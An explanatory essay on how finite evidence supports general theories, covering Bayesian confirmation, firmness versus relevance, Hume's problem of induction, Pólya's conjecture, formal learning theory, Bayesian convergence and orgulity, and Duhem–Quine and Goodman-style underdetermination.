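# How Finite Evidence Supports General Theories: Underdetermination, Measures of Support and Forecasts about Future AI

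## What it means for evidence to support a theory

In the philosophy of science, evidence confirms a claim when it makes the claim more credible, even if it doesn't prove it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* gives the examples of a positive allergy test, which confirms that the patient has the allergy, and dark clouds, which confirm that it will soon rain. This sense of "confirm" is weaker than the everyday one, since the test can be wrong and it may not rain. Scientists depend on confirmation because they observe a limited number of things and propose theories about far more. Philosophers study when evidence supports such a theory, how strongly, and what assumptions that support requires.

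The stock example is the claim that all ravens are black. This is a general law, meaning a claim about every case of a kind, including ravens nobody has seen and ravens that have not hatched yet. Evidence entails a claim when the claim cannot be false if the evidence is true. Sprenger's *Confirmation and Induction* uses the case of someone who has observed 100 ravens, all of them black. These sightings entail that black ravens exist, but not that the next raven will be black, let alone that all ravens are. A single white raven would entail that the law is false. The 100 sightings neither prove nor refute the law, yet most people would think they give it some support, and a theory of confirmation is an attempt to say what that support consists of.

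Jean Nicod held in 1924 that an F that is also G counts in favour of the law that all Fs are Gs, and that an F without G counts against it. In the 1940s Carl Gustav Hempel made this precise by proposing that an observation confirms a law if it entails what the law implies about the objects observed. His definition also lets a white shoe confirm that all ravens are black, which is known as the raven paradox. Instances do little to explain how evidence supports Newton's law of gravitation. That evidence included spots on telescopic images, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) points out that a description of such spots shares no vocabulary with the law. The hypothetico-deductive view, a version of which William Whewell defended in the 1840s, handles such cases better. It holds that a hypothesis gains support when an observation follows from it, usually with the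 help of auxiliary assumptions about such things as instruments, and the observation then turns out to be true.

Karl Popper held that scientists deduce predictions from their theories and try hard to refute them, but he denied that passing these tests supports a theory. A theory that survives has shown its worth so far but has not become probable. John Maynard Keynes in 1921, Rudolf Carnap in 1950 and then the Bayesians instead used probability to measure support, and the Bayesian theory is now the most popular. Probability has the advantage that it can handle hypotheses from which no particular observation follows. Hájek and Joyce give the example of a fair coin in *Confirmation*. Any sequence of heads and tails is compatible with the coin being fair, so deduction alone cannot count against that hypothesis, although 95 heads in 100 throws plainly should.

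### Bayes' theorem

Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H, a number between 0 and 1, and P(H|E) for its probability given the evidence E. By definition, P(H|E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E). The same definition the other way round makes P(E|H) equal to P(H and E) divided by P(H). Put the two together and Bayes' theorem drops out:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, before the evidence, and P(H|E) is its posterior probability, after the evidence. P(E|H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the total probability of the evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true, and equals P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not-H) × P(E|not-H).

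Another form is often easier to use. The odds on H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1/4 means odds of 1 to 3. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence E changes the odds of a hypothesis H only through the likelihood ratio, P(E|H) / P(E|not-H). If E is just as probable when H is false as when H is true, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so E doesn't support H even if P(E|H) is high.

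In an invented example, a naturalist lands on an island and considers only two possibilities: all the ravens there are black (the law), or nine in ten are black and the rest white. The naturalist gives each a probability of 1/2, then picks a raven at random, and it is black. The likelihood is 1 if the law is true and 0.9 if it is false, so P(E) is 0.95 and the posterior is 0.5 × 1 / 0.95, or about 53%. In odds form, the odds on the law go from 1:1 to about 1.11:1. If the island has plenty of ravens, each further black one multiplies the odds by about 1.11 again. After ten black ravens in total, the law's probability is about 74%, though a single white raven would reduce it to zero.

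The result in this example depends heavily on considering only two possibilities. "Not all ravens are black" covers an island where 99% are black, an island where half are, and endless others, and P(E|not-H) is an average over all of these, weighted by how probable each one is. Someone who thinks the most likely exception is one white raven in a million will learn almost nothing about whether all ravens are black from seeing ten black ones.

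Bayes' theorem also shows that the hypothetico-deductive view was right to count a successful prediction as support for a hypothesis. If H entails E, the likelihood P(E | H) is 1, so the posterior is P(H) / P(E). This is higher than the prior as long as H had some probability to begin with and E was not already certain, and the less expected E was, the larger the increase.

Philosophers disagree about what these probabilities are. Keynes and Carnap took them to be logical relations between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, objective in the way entailment is. Carnap tried to derive the numbers from the form of the sentences alone, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts that attempt as a failure. Most Bayesians now treat probabilities as degrees of belief, which can be pictured as the betting odds a person would consider fair. Bayes' theorem holds on either view, but if probabilities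 are degrees of belief, two naturalists can start from different priors, reason without any mistake and end with different posteriors, while agreeing that each black raven multiplies the odds by 1.11.

### Firmness and relevance

Take a disease that one person in a thousand has, and a test that gives the right result for 99% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and for 99% of those who do not (its specificity). Maguire and Looi (2024), in *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry*, work out what to expect when 100,000 people take it:

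| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 people who test positive, 99 (9%) have the disease. The odds form gives the same answer, because prior odds of 1 to 999 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 99 (0.99 divided by 0.01) are roughly 1 to 10. The positive result multiplies the probability of the disease by 90, but the patient still probably does not have it.

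Whether the test "confirmed" the disease depends on whether the word means firmness or relevance. Firmness is how probable a hypothesis is given all the evidence, and relevance is how much a piece of evidence changes that probability. A hypothesis H is confirmed in the firmness sense if P(H|E) is above a chosen threshold, which may be 1/2 or much closer to 1. It is confirmed in the relevance sense if P(H|E) is higher than P(H). (Carnap wrote of "firmness" and "increase of firmness"; Hájek and Joyce write of absolute and incremental confirmation.) The positive test confirms the disease in the relevance sense, because it raises the probability from 0.1% to 9%, but 9% is far too low for firmness. The test also lowers the probability that the patient is healthy from 99.9% to 91%, so it counts as evidence against that hypothesis, even though health remains much more probable than disease.

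*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) reports an example from Germany's Robert Koch Institute of one coronavirus rapid test used in two settings. The test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, so a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 40. Where 5 in 10,000 people were infected, someone who tested positive had a 2% chance of being infected. Where 1 in 10 were infected, the chance was 81.6%. If the likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence, a positive result was equally strong evidence in both settings, but it made infection probable only in the second.

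Further evidence can make a hypothesis probable even when the first piece did not. Maguire and Looi calculate that a second positive result would raise the probability that their patient has the condition from 9% to 91%. That figure assumes that the two tests err independently. If something lasting in the patient's blood caused a false positive on the first test, it will probably cause another on the second, so the repeat adds much less support. Even a long run of favourable evidence may not make a hypothesis probable. Salmon, in *Confirmation and Relevance*, notes that the probability could in principle rise with every new instance without ever exceeding 1/4.

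Scientists talk about support in both ways. According to Sprenger, many physicists in the first years after Einstein proposed general relativity did not find the theory particularly probable, because it was so counterintuitive. But they agreed that its successes, such as predicting the bending of starlight by the sun, confirmed it well, which makes sense only if "confirmed" refers to relevance.

### What goes wrong when people confuse the two

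Research on this has most often studied doctors. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive screening mammogram at 70–80%, when the correct figure was 7.8%. The physicians seem to have assumed that good evidence for a disease makes the disease probable. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems of this sort, and supplied the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity for each. Between 65% and 93% of the answers to each problem were wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. Half of the problems asked for an exact figure, so some of those errors may be arithmetic mistakes. Arithmetic does not explain the results on the other half, where participants chose from four options and did about as well as if they had guessed. The sample of physicians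 is small, but the result is consistent with decades of earlier work.

A practitioner can avoid this confusion, handle the likelihood ratio perfectly, and still greatly overestimate the probability of disease by starting from a prior that is too high. In the survey reported in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, practitioners overestimated that probability by 2 to 10 times, both before and after the test, and most of the error came from priors that were too high.

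The confusion can do more harm in court. Suppose a child says that the father has been abusive, and a forensic psychiatrist takes the statement to confirm guilt. If the child hadn't said this, the psychiatrist might have attributed the silence to violence and taken that to confirm guilt too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this case from Robyn Dawes, who thought such reasoning untenable. The statement and the silence can both confirm guilt in the firmness sense, because guilt may be probable whatever the child says, but they can't both confirm it in the relevance sense. P(H) is a weighted average of P(H|E) and P(H|not-E), so if one of the two is above P(H), the other must be below it. An observation that supports a hypothesis in the relevance sense must therefore count against it, at least slightly, when absent.

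Philosophers have also confused relevance (whether evidence raises a theory's probability) with firmness (how probable the theory is given the evidence). Popper used the throw of a fair die to argue that Carnap's theory was contradictory. Learning that an even number came up raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not a six" from 5/6 to 2/3. The news therefore supports "six" and undermines "not a six", although "not a six" is still twice as probable. Salmon explains that these claims contradict each other only if "confirms" means relevance in one and firmness in the other. Carnap had invited the mistake by using "confirms" for relevance and "degree of confirmation" for firmness in the first edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, as he admitted in the second.

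A more recent argument that confuses probability with support is Tom Stoneham's against coherentism, the view that beliefs can justify one another without resting on a foundation. Stoneham argued that coherentists must sometimes rate "p and q" as more probable than p alone, which the rules of probability forbid. Peijnenburg (2009), in *A case of confusing probability and confirmation*, replies with the example of two children, Bobby and Billy, whose sexes are unknown. Learning that they are twins leaves the probability that each is a girl at 1/2, but raises the probability that both are girls from 0.25 to about 0.27, because identical twins always have the same sex. The conjunction gains more support than either part but is still less probable than either. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, suggest that people who rate a conjunction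 as more probable than one of its parts are similarly judging how strongly the evidence supports each claim, and judging it soundly, when they were asked about probability. Other experimenters doubt that this explains much of the error.

Hempel's mistake has the widest consequences. He required that evidence which confirms a hypothesis also confirm everything that the hypothesis entails. For firmness this is correct, since a consequence can never be less probable than the hypothesis it follows from. For relevance it fails, as Carnap showed with a chess tournament in which each of ten players is equally likely to win:

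| | Local | From out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

A spectator now hears that a woman won. The probability that the winner came from out of town rises from 1/2 to 3/5. But "the winner came from out of town" entails "the winner came from out of town or is a senior", and the probability of this weaker claim falls from 7/10 to 3/5. The weaker claim would also be true if a local senior had won, but both local seniors are men, so the news rules that out. Similarly, a forecast that follows from a theory can come true even if the theory is false. Evidence that supports the theory can therefore make the forecast less probable, if it counts heavily enough against the other ways the forecast could come true.

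## Why finite observations never entail a general law

Suppose a naturalist has examined n ravens and all of them were black. These observations do not entail the law that all ravens are black, because they could all be true while the law is false. For example, a world could contain those n black ravens and a white one that the naturalist has not yet examined, without any contradiction. This holds whether n is a hundred or a billion, because there could always be one more raven. The white raven could also be the next one the naturalist examines, so the observations do not entail that the next raven will be black either.

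The argument assumes that there could be another, unobserved raven. Someone who empties a pocket and finds four coins, all silver, has evidence that entails "all the coins that were in this pocket are silver", but only given the further premise that the pocket held no other coins. For laws of nature, the corresponding premise, that no instances remain unobserved, is almost never available. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the law that all metals conduct electricity. Even if the universe contained only finitely many pieces of metal and someone had tested them all, they would not know that none was left unless they had searched every region of space and time, because "there are no more pieces" is itself a claim about everything that exists.

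### What a counterexample can do

One white raven, by contrast, entails that the law is false. Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) defines two terms for it from formal learning theory, the mathematical study of which methods of inquiry lead to the truth. A hypothesis is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite set of observations will eventually contradict it. It is verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite set of observations will eventually entail it. "All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable, and the reverse is true of "some raven is not black". (Both classifications assume that any non-black raven will eventually be observed.) In practice, a refutation also depends on the observation being correct, and a scientist who hears of a white raven may reasonably suspect that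 the bird was painted or was really a gull.

Finite observations can't even conclusively refute a statistical law, since no finite run of heads and tails, however lopsided, contradicts the hypothesis that a coin is fair. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, points out that even an infinite sequence in which a third of the tosses come up heads is possible with a fair coin. Statisticians reject such hypotheses when the result would be too improbable if they were true, but they have to choose a cut-off, and any cut-off that allows them to reject fairness will sometimes lead them to reject it when the coin is fair.

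A law that allows exceptions can be impossible to refute with finite observations even if it doesn't mention probability. For example, a sample of 100 white swans and 50 black ones is consistent with both "all but finitely many swans are white" and "all but finitely many swans are black", because either group could be the exceptions. The same is true of any other finite count.

### Hume's argument

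The white raven world leaves open whether the n black ravens at least make the law probable. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that experience gives us no reason to draw any conclusion about things we have not experienced, including any about what is probable.

We could infer from observed ravens to unobserved ones if we knew that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, or that nature is uniform. Hume asked how anyone could know this. He recognised two kinds of argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains why he thought neither would work. A demonstrative argument, which relies on logic alone, cannot establish the premise, because nature could change its course tomorrow without contradiction. An argument from experience would infer that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far. But this inference also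 goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it assumes the premise it was supposed to support.

Saying only that nature will *probably* stay uniform is still circular, since the evidence for that is again the past. Bayes' theorem does not remove the circularity. A Bayesian who gives most of the prior probability to orderly worlds will conclude that the future resembles the past, but only because the prior already assumes uniformity. The assumption would also have to specify which regularities continue, since past observations always fit more than one. Hume did not suggest that people stop making these inferences, but his argument shows that the inferences cannot rest on logic and past observation alone.

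### How long a false generalisation can survive

In some mathematical cases, people have counted the favourable instances exactly. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes. We can score a number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Thus 10 = 2 × 5 scores +1, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1, and 1, which has no prime factors, scores +1. The running total of the scores from 1 onwards starts 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that the total never rises above zero after the first number. *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (Humphries, 2011) reports that his numerical evidence went up to 1,500.

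A computer check in 1955 extended the evidence to 802,000 without finding an exception. Three years later C. B. Haselgrove disproved the conjecture, showing that it fails infinitely often. Haselgrove's method did not identify any of these exceptions or give an upper limit for the first one. Lehman (1960), in *On Liouville's Function*, gave the first explicit counterexample, 906,180,359, where the total is +1, but could not say whether it was the smallest. Tanaka (1980), in *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*, computed the total for every number up to a billion and found that it first becomes positive at 906,150,257. The total is negative for every number from 587 to 906,150,255.

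So the conjecture passed more than 906 million consecutive tests and was false. All the counterexamples Tanaka found lie within a stretch of about 338,000 numbers, after which the total goes negative again. *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function* describes a later search up to 250 billion that found no others. Fewer than one in 700,000 of the numbers searched is a counterexample, so someone who tested numbers at random instead of in order would probably also have needed a very large number of tests to find one.

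Mathematicians had reason to doubt Pólya's conjecture well before anyone found an exception. In 1942, A. E. Ingham showed that if it were true, certain numbers connected with the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes, would satisfy exact equations with whole-number coefficients. Such a coincidence seemed unlikely, and Humphries writes that Haselgrove's disproof was no major surprise. Ingham's result was a better guide to whether the conjecture was true than the many cases in which it held.

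Mathematicians have checked the Riemann hypothesis in even more cases, but have not proved or disproved it. Under the hypothesis, every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except the "trivial" zeros, whose positions are already known. Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3 · 10¹²*, confirmed this for the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 non-trivial zeros, using arithmetic with rigorous bounds on rounding errors. These zeros do not entail the hypothesis, for the same reason that 906 million totals did not entail Pólya's conjecture.

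A proof that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 settled the Riemann Hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found it while working with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, after running several independent checkers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof covers all the zeros because it derives the hypothesis from axioms. We have no axioms that imply the colour of ravens, so we can support a general law about ravens only with the ravens we have observed.

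### What the long run guarantees

Formal learning theorists concede that the next raven could always be white, and ask which rules for forming beliefs are certain to reach the truth eventually. Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold began this work in the 1960s, and philosophers including Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte developed it. One good rule for ravens is to accept the law that all ravens are black after seeing the first black one, and keep it until a non-black one appears. Someone who follows this rule changes their mind at most once. If the law is true, they are right from the start, and if it is false, a non-black raven eventually appears and they are right to reject the law from then on.

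Other policies do worse. If all ravens are black, a sceptic who never goes beyond what the evidence entails will never answer the question. A contrarian who has seen only black ravens but insists that a white one exists must eventually accept the law, or stay wrong forever if it is true. If a white raven then appears, the contrarian will have to change their mind a second time.

A person who follows the good rule never learns that it has reached the truth. As William James put it, "no bell tolls". Someone applying the rule to Pólya's conjecture would have accepted the false conjecture for 906 million numbers and rejected it at 906,150,257, which is a success by the theory's standards.

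Wesley Salmon objected that convergence in the long run is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. A rule could predict a white raven for the first million birds, then switch to sensible predictions and still converge. *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* (Schulte, 2001) studies what happens when an inquirer also aims to avoid retractions. For ravens, this aim rules out such a rule. As long as every raven so far has been black, the only permissible answers are "all ravens are black" and "no opinion yet". This answers part of Salmon's objection, but "no opinion yet" remains permissible after a million ravens, and the theory gives no figure for how confident anyone should be by then.

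The guarantee also depends on the question. No observation ever contradicts either of the two hypotheses about swans, so someone who keeps a conjecture until it is contradicted may keep a false one forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that works, which is to switch hypotheses whenever more than 70% of the swans observed so far have the other colour. If one of the hypotheses is true, its exceptions run out and the swans that fit it eventually become an overwhelming majority. However, the number of switches has no upper limit, since a long enough run of the other colour always forces another one.

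If white ravens could exist but stay hidden forever, no rule for inferring general laws from observations is guaranteed to work, even for ravens. A world with a hidden white raven and a world with no white ravens would produce the same observations, so any rule gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, complains that statisticians and formal epistemologists have said almost nothing to justify the full inference from "all the ravens we have seen are black" to "all ravens are black".

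### Bayesian convergence

Bayesians have guarantees of their own, and for ravens the proof takes three lines. Let L be the law and Eₙ the claim that the first n ravens are black. Since L entails Eₙ, Bayes' theorem gives

P(L|Eₙ) = P(L) / P(Eₙ)

As n grows, P(Eₙ) falls towards P(L), the probability that all the ravens are black. The fraction therefore approaches 1, as long as P(L) is above zero.

The proof assumes that the probability of a general law equals the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer lists of its instances. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir made the same assumption in 1982 and proved a much broader theorem. It covers every hypothesis that a suitable formal language can express, provided that the evidence would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds. As evidence accumulates, the probability of a true hypothesis goes to 1 and that of a false one to 0, except in a set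 of worlds with total prior probability zero. Two people with different priors also end up agreeing if they initially gave probability zero to the same claims.

James Hawthorne's version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004), uses likelihood ratios and applies directly to statistical hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, and the rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on fairness by 0.5/0.6 and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.4, so a head and a tail together multiply them by about 1.04. After 500 tosses, half of them heads, the odds on fairness have risen by a factor of about 27,000. An unlucky excess of heads could still favour the false hypothesis, but this becomes less probable as the tosses continue. Evidence can thus make a statistical hypothesis very improbable, though it can never refute it.

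This argument requires that the tosses be at least nearly independent of one another on each hypothesis, and that the two hypotheses predict different frequencies. Belot imagines an inquirer who wants to know from the tosses alone whether a coin favours heads or tails, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will answer only the first question. Convergence can also be very slow. If the rival to "all ravens are black" is that one raven in a million is white, it takes about 4.6 million black ravens to multiply the odds on the law by 100.

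Whether a Bayesian converges on the true hypothesis also depends on the number of possible outcomes, as shown by results that David Freedman published in 1963 and Belot reviews. If a chance process has finitely many possible outcomes, like a coin toss or a die roll, a Bayesian who rules out no region of hypotheses in advance is practically certain to converge on the truth. If it has infinitely many, an equally open prior can lead the Bayesian to settle on the wrong hypothesis.

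### Are Bayesians too sure of themselves?

In the theorem of Gaifman and Snir, the worlds where convergence fails have probability zero under the Bayesian's own prior. Belot thinks this is a serious defect and calls it "orgulity", an old word for pride.

Suppose an agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, that is, whether it repeats a fixed block forever. Any finite string of digits is compatible with either answer. If the agent is open-minded, in the sense that no finite string settles its opinion for good, we can build a sequence that makes it change its mind forever. We show it digits from a periodic sequence until it thinks periodicity more likely than not, then digits from a non-periodic one until it changes its mind, and repeat. Belot proves that sequences of this kind are typical for open-minded agents,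 in a standard topological sense, even though every such agent is certain that it will not meet one.

Belot acknowledges that non-Bayesian methods also fail on sequences like these. His complaint is that only Bayesians have to be certain that they won't fail. A Bayesian could correctly answer that a topologically typical set can have negligible probability, but this does not explain why rationality should forbid even a small doubt about success.

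Belot anticipates the suggestion that Bayesians should not be open-minded about such questions. Suppose the digits record the motion of a moon that may be chaotic or periodic. It would be strange if rationality required the astronomer to think that some finite record could settle the matter whatever came later. A related problem affects every Bayesian, open-minded or not. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of snow each day, and it snows on exactly the days when the forecaster thought snow less likely than not. The forecasts would be terrible forever, even though the forecaster was certain from the outset that this would not happen.

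Adam Elga replied in 2016 by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, P(Eₙ) in the raven proof can level off above P(L), because the probability that the first white raven comes after the nth raven need not shrink to zero as n grows. P(L|Eₙ) then stays below 1 in the limit, even if all ravens are black, and the Bayesian can admit in advance that convergence might fail. *Deceptive Credences* (2021) objects that such agents give a positive probability to being misled by the evidence in the long run, and that calling them modest is at least problematic. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, defend the force of the original argument against other critics, who they think have attributed to it stronger conditions than Belot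 endorses.

Huttegger (2015) gives the most practical reply in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, arguing that most of the worry disappears if we consider a very large but finite number of observations. Nobody ever sees an infinite sequence, and at any finite stage Bayesians can be as modest as they like. After a thousand black ravens, they can still give some probability to a white one, and so to the law being false. This seems right, but a Bayesian's estimate of how many observations will be enough also comes from the prior. A mathematician who felt sure that Pólya's conjecture, if false, would fail somewhere in the first 800,000 numbers would have been sure by 1955 that it was true.

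## How the same evidence fits rival theories

Suppose someone spends exactly $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They cannot have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. If they bought at least one of each fruit, four combinations are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses this example to introduce underdetermination, in which the evidence does not settle which of several theories to believe.

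Scientific evidence can be compatible with several theories for two reasons. A failed prediction does not show which of the assumptions behind it was false (holist underdetermination). When a theory's predictions succeed, other theories may fit the same results equally well (contrastive underdetermination).

### When a prediction fails

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own. To derive a prediction, they also need auxiliary assumptions, such as how their instruments work and what else is acting on the objects they study. Suppose a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together entail that an observation O will occur, but O does not occur. Then at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but we cannot tell which from logic alone.

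One of Duhem's examples was Léon Foucault's experiment on light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Physicists concluded from Foucault's result that light is slower in water and that the particle theory was therefore false. Duhem replied that the result counted only against the particle theory together with its assumptions about how water acts on the particles. Physicists could have changed those assumptions and still held that light consists of particles, if they had thought it worth the effort. Even the claim that light is slower in water depended on auxiliary assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the observed outcome was only that a greenish spot of light appeared to the right of a whitish one.

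Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers had to choose between giving up Newton's theory and giving up an assumption they had used with it. Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated from the theory, but the calculation also assumed that the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up that assumption. They worked out where an eighth planet would have to be to disturb Uranus in this way, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's closest point to the sun was also shifting in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and nobody explained the shift satisfactorily until Einstein developed his general theory of relativity.

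Looking for a planet was reasonable in both cases, as a calculation with invented numbers can show. Suppose an astronomer gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption that there is no further planet a probability of 0.6, and treats the two as independent. (Uranus itself was discovered only in 1781, so there was little reason to think that all the planets were known.) The probability that both are true is then 0.54, and the failed prediction rules this out. If the observed orbit is equally probable on each of the three remaining combinations, the probability of Newton's theory falls only to 0.78, while the probability that there is no further planet falls to 0.13. An astronomer who used similar numbers for Mercury would have looked for Vulcan. Only further observation showed that the two cases differed. Newton's theory also turned out to be false, although that was not why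 the prediction for Uranus failed.

### Can any theory be saved?

Duhem made this argument about physics. Later philosophers extended it to other sciences, since a biologist who tests what a gene does must also assume a lot about what other genes do. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge in 1951. He compared a person's beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, and then sees none, could give up the belief. They could also decide that they are on a different street, that they are wrong about what brick looks like, or that they are hallucinating. Quine concluded that a person can keep any belief "come what may" by changing enough of the others, and that even the laws of logic are open to revision. He did not think such drastic changes were sensible, and he held that people prefer the revision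 that disturbs the fewest central beliefs and leaves the simplest web.

Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), objected that the word "can" in Quine's claim is ambiguous. It could mean that people are psychologically able to keep a belief whatever the evidence, which is true, or that keeping it would be reasonable. Only the second meaning matters to the theory of knowledge, and Laudan found no good argument for it. We can always make a theory consistent with an awkward observation by dropping the auxiliary assumptions that led to the failed prediction. But those assumptions usually contributed to successful predictions too, so the theory loses the support those predictions gave it.

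A better rescue replaces the deleted assumptions with new ones that entail what was observed, as astronomers did when they posited Neptune to explain Uranus's orbit. Laudan pointed out that nobody has proved that a non-trivial replacement always exists. Even when one does, it may not be worth believing. A suitable planet inside Mercury's orbit would have explained the shift in that orbit, but repeated searches never confirmed one.

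Laudan also separated two claims about how many rivals survive. The weaker is that every theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well. The stronger, which he called egalitarian, is that the evidence supports all of a theory's rivals equally well. In the shopping example, the weaker claim would mean that more than one basket matches the bill, and the stronger that every basket does, including the one with six oranges. Laudan charged that the available arguments supported at most the weaker claim, but that Quine in his early work, Thomas Kuhn and several sociologists of science drew conclusions that need the stronger one, such as that the shared methods of science can never decide between theories.

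His counterexample to the stronger claim is an eighteenth-century dispute about the shape of the Earth. Newton's theory implied that the Earth bulges at the equator, while the followers of Descartes held that it does not. Both sides accepted the same surveying techniques, which presupposed neither theory. The Paris Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to take the measurements. The scientists who assembled the evidence generally favoured the Cartesian view, but they agreed with everyone else that the Earth was wider at the equator. The result decided between these two theories, though it did not prove Newton's or exclude every other possible rival.

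Laudan relies on principles of good reasoning to rule out unreasonable revisions. Quine can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that those principles are part of the web of belief and so are also open to revision. Someone who changed them along with their other beliefs might find the result perfectly reasonable by their new standards. This shows that no principle of reasoning is beyond question, but it would not have helped the Cartesians much, since they accepted the same principles as the Newtonians and those principles counted against Cartesian theory.

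Mary Hesse thought it "only a short step" from Quine's view to explaining scientists' criteria for choosing theories by social factors instead of logical ones. Laudan answered that underdetermination concerns logical relations between statements and implies nothing about what causes scientists to believe them. Social interests may well influence scientists, but showing this requires historical or sociological evidence.

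### Black ravens and "blite" ravens

Even when every prediction succeeds and every auxiliary assumption is correct, the evidence still fits more than one theory. Curves provide the simplest example. The points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on the line y = x. They also lie on every curve of the form

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

because the added term is zero at each of the three points, whatever the number c. At x = 4 the line predicts 4, but the curve predicts 4 + 6c, which can be any number at all. A fourth observation would eliminate all but one of these curves. We could then multiply the added term by (x − 4) and have infinitely many again.

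In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how to do the same with ordinary general laws. His invented word "grue" applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version for ravens, using the year 2061, when Halley's comet is next due:

An object is *blite* if it is examined by 2061 and is black, or is not examined by 2061 and is white.

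If all ravens are blite, those that nobody examines by 2061 are white all along, so the definition does not require any raven to change colour.

Suppose that a naturalist examines a raven in 2026 and finds that it is black. The raven is an instance of "all ravens are black". Because it is black and was examined by 2061, it is also blite, and so an instance of "all ravens are blite". The same is true of every raven anyone has examined. On Hempel's definition of confirmation, each sighting therefore confirms both laws. It also confirms that a raven first examined after 2061 will be white. If we replace "white" with "purple" in the definition of blite, the same sightings confirm that the raven will be purple.

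Bayes' theorem doesn't separate the two laws either. Under both, the probability that a raven examined in 2026 is black is 1, so the likelihoods are equal and each black raven raises the probabilities of both laws in the same proportion. If the naturalist began by thinking "all ravens are black" a million times more probable than "all ravens are blite", it will still be a million times more probable after any number of such observations. The naturalist's preference is probably correct, but it comes from the prior probabilities rather than the observations.

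Goodman argued that we can't ban words like "blite" from scientific laws just because they mention a date, since whether a word mentions a date depends on which words we start with. An object is "whack", the reverse of "blite", if it is examined by 2061 and is white, or is not examined by 2061 and is black. People who grew up with "blite" and "whack" as their basic colour words would have to mention the date to explain "black", as "examined by 2061 and blite, or not examined by 2061 and whack".

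Another suggestion is to allow only predicates that pick out natural kinds or properties. But natural things also change their behaviour at thresholds. Water is solid below 0 °C and liquid above it, yet it still counts as a natural kind, so it is hard to say why a threshold in time should disqualify "blite". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this approach has had little success.

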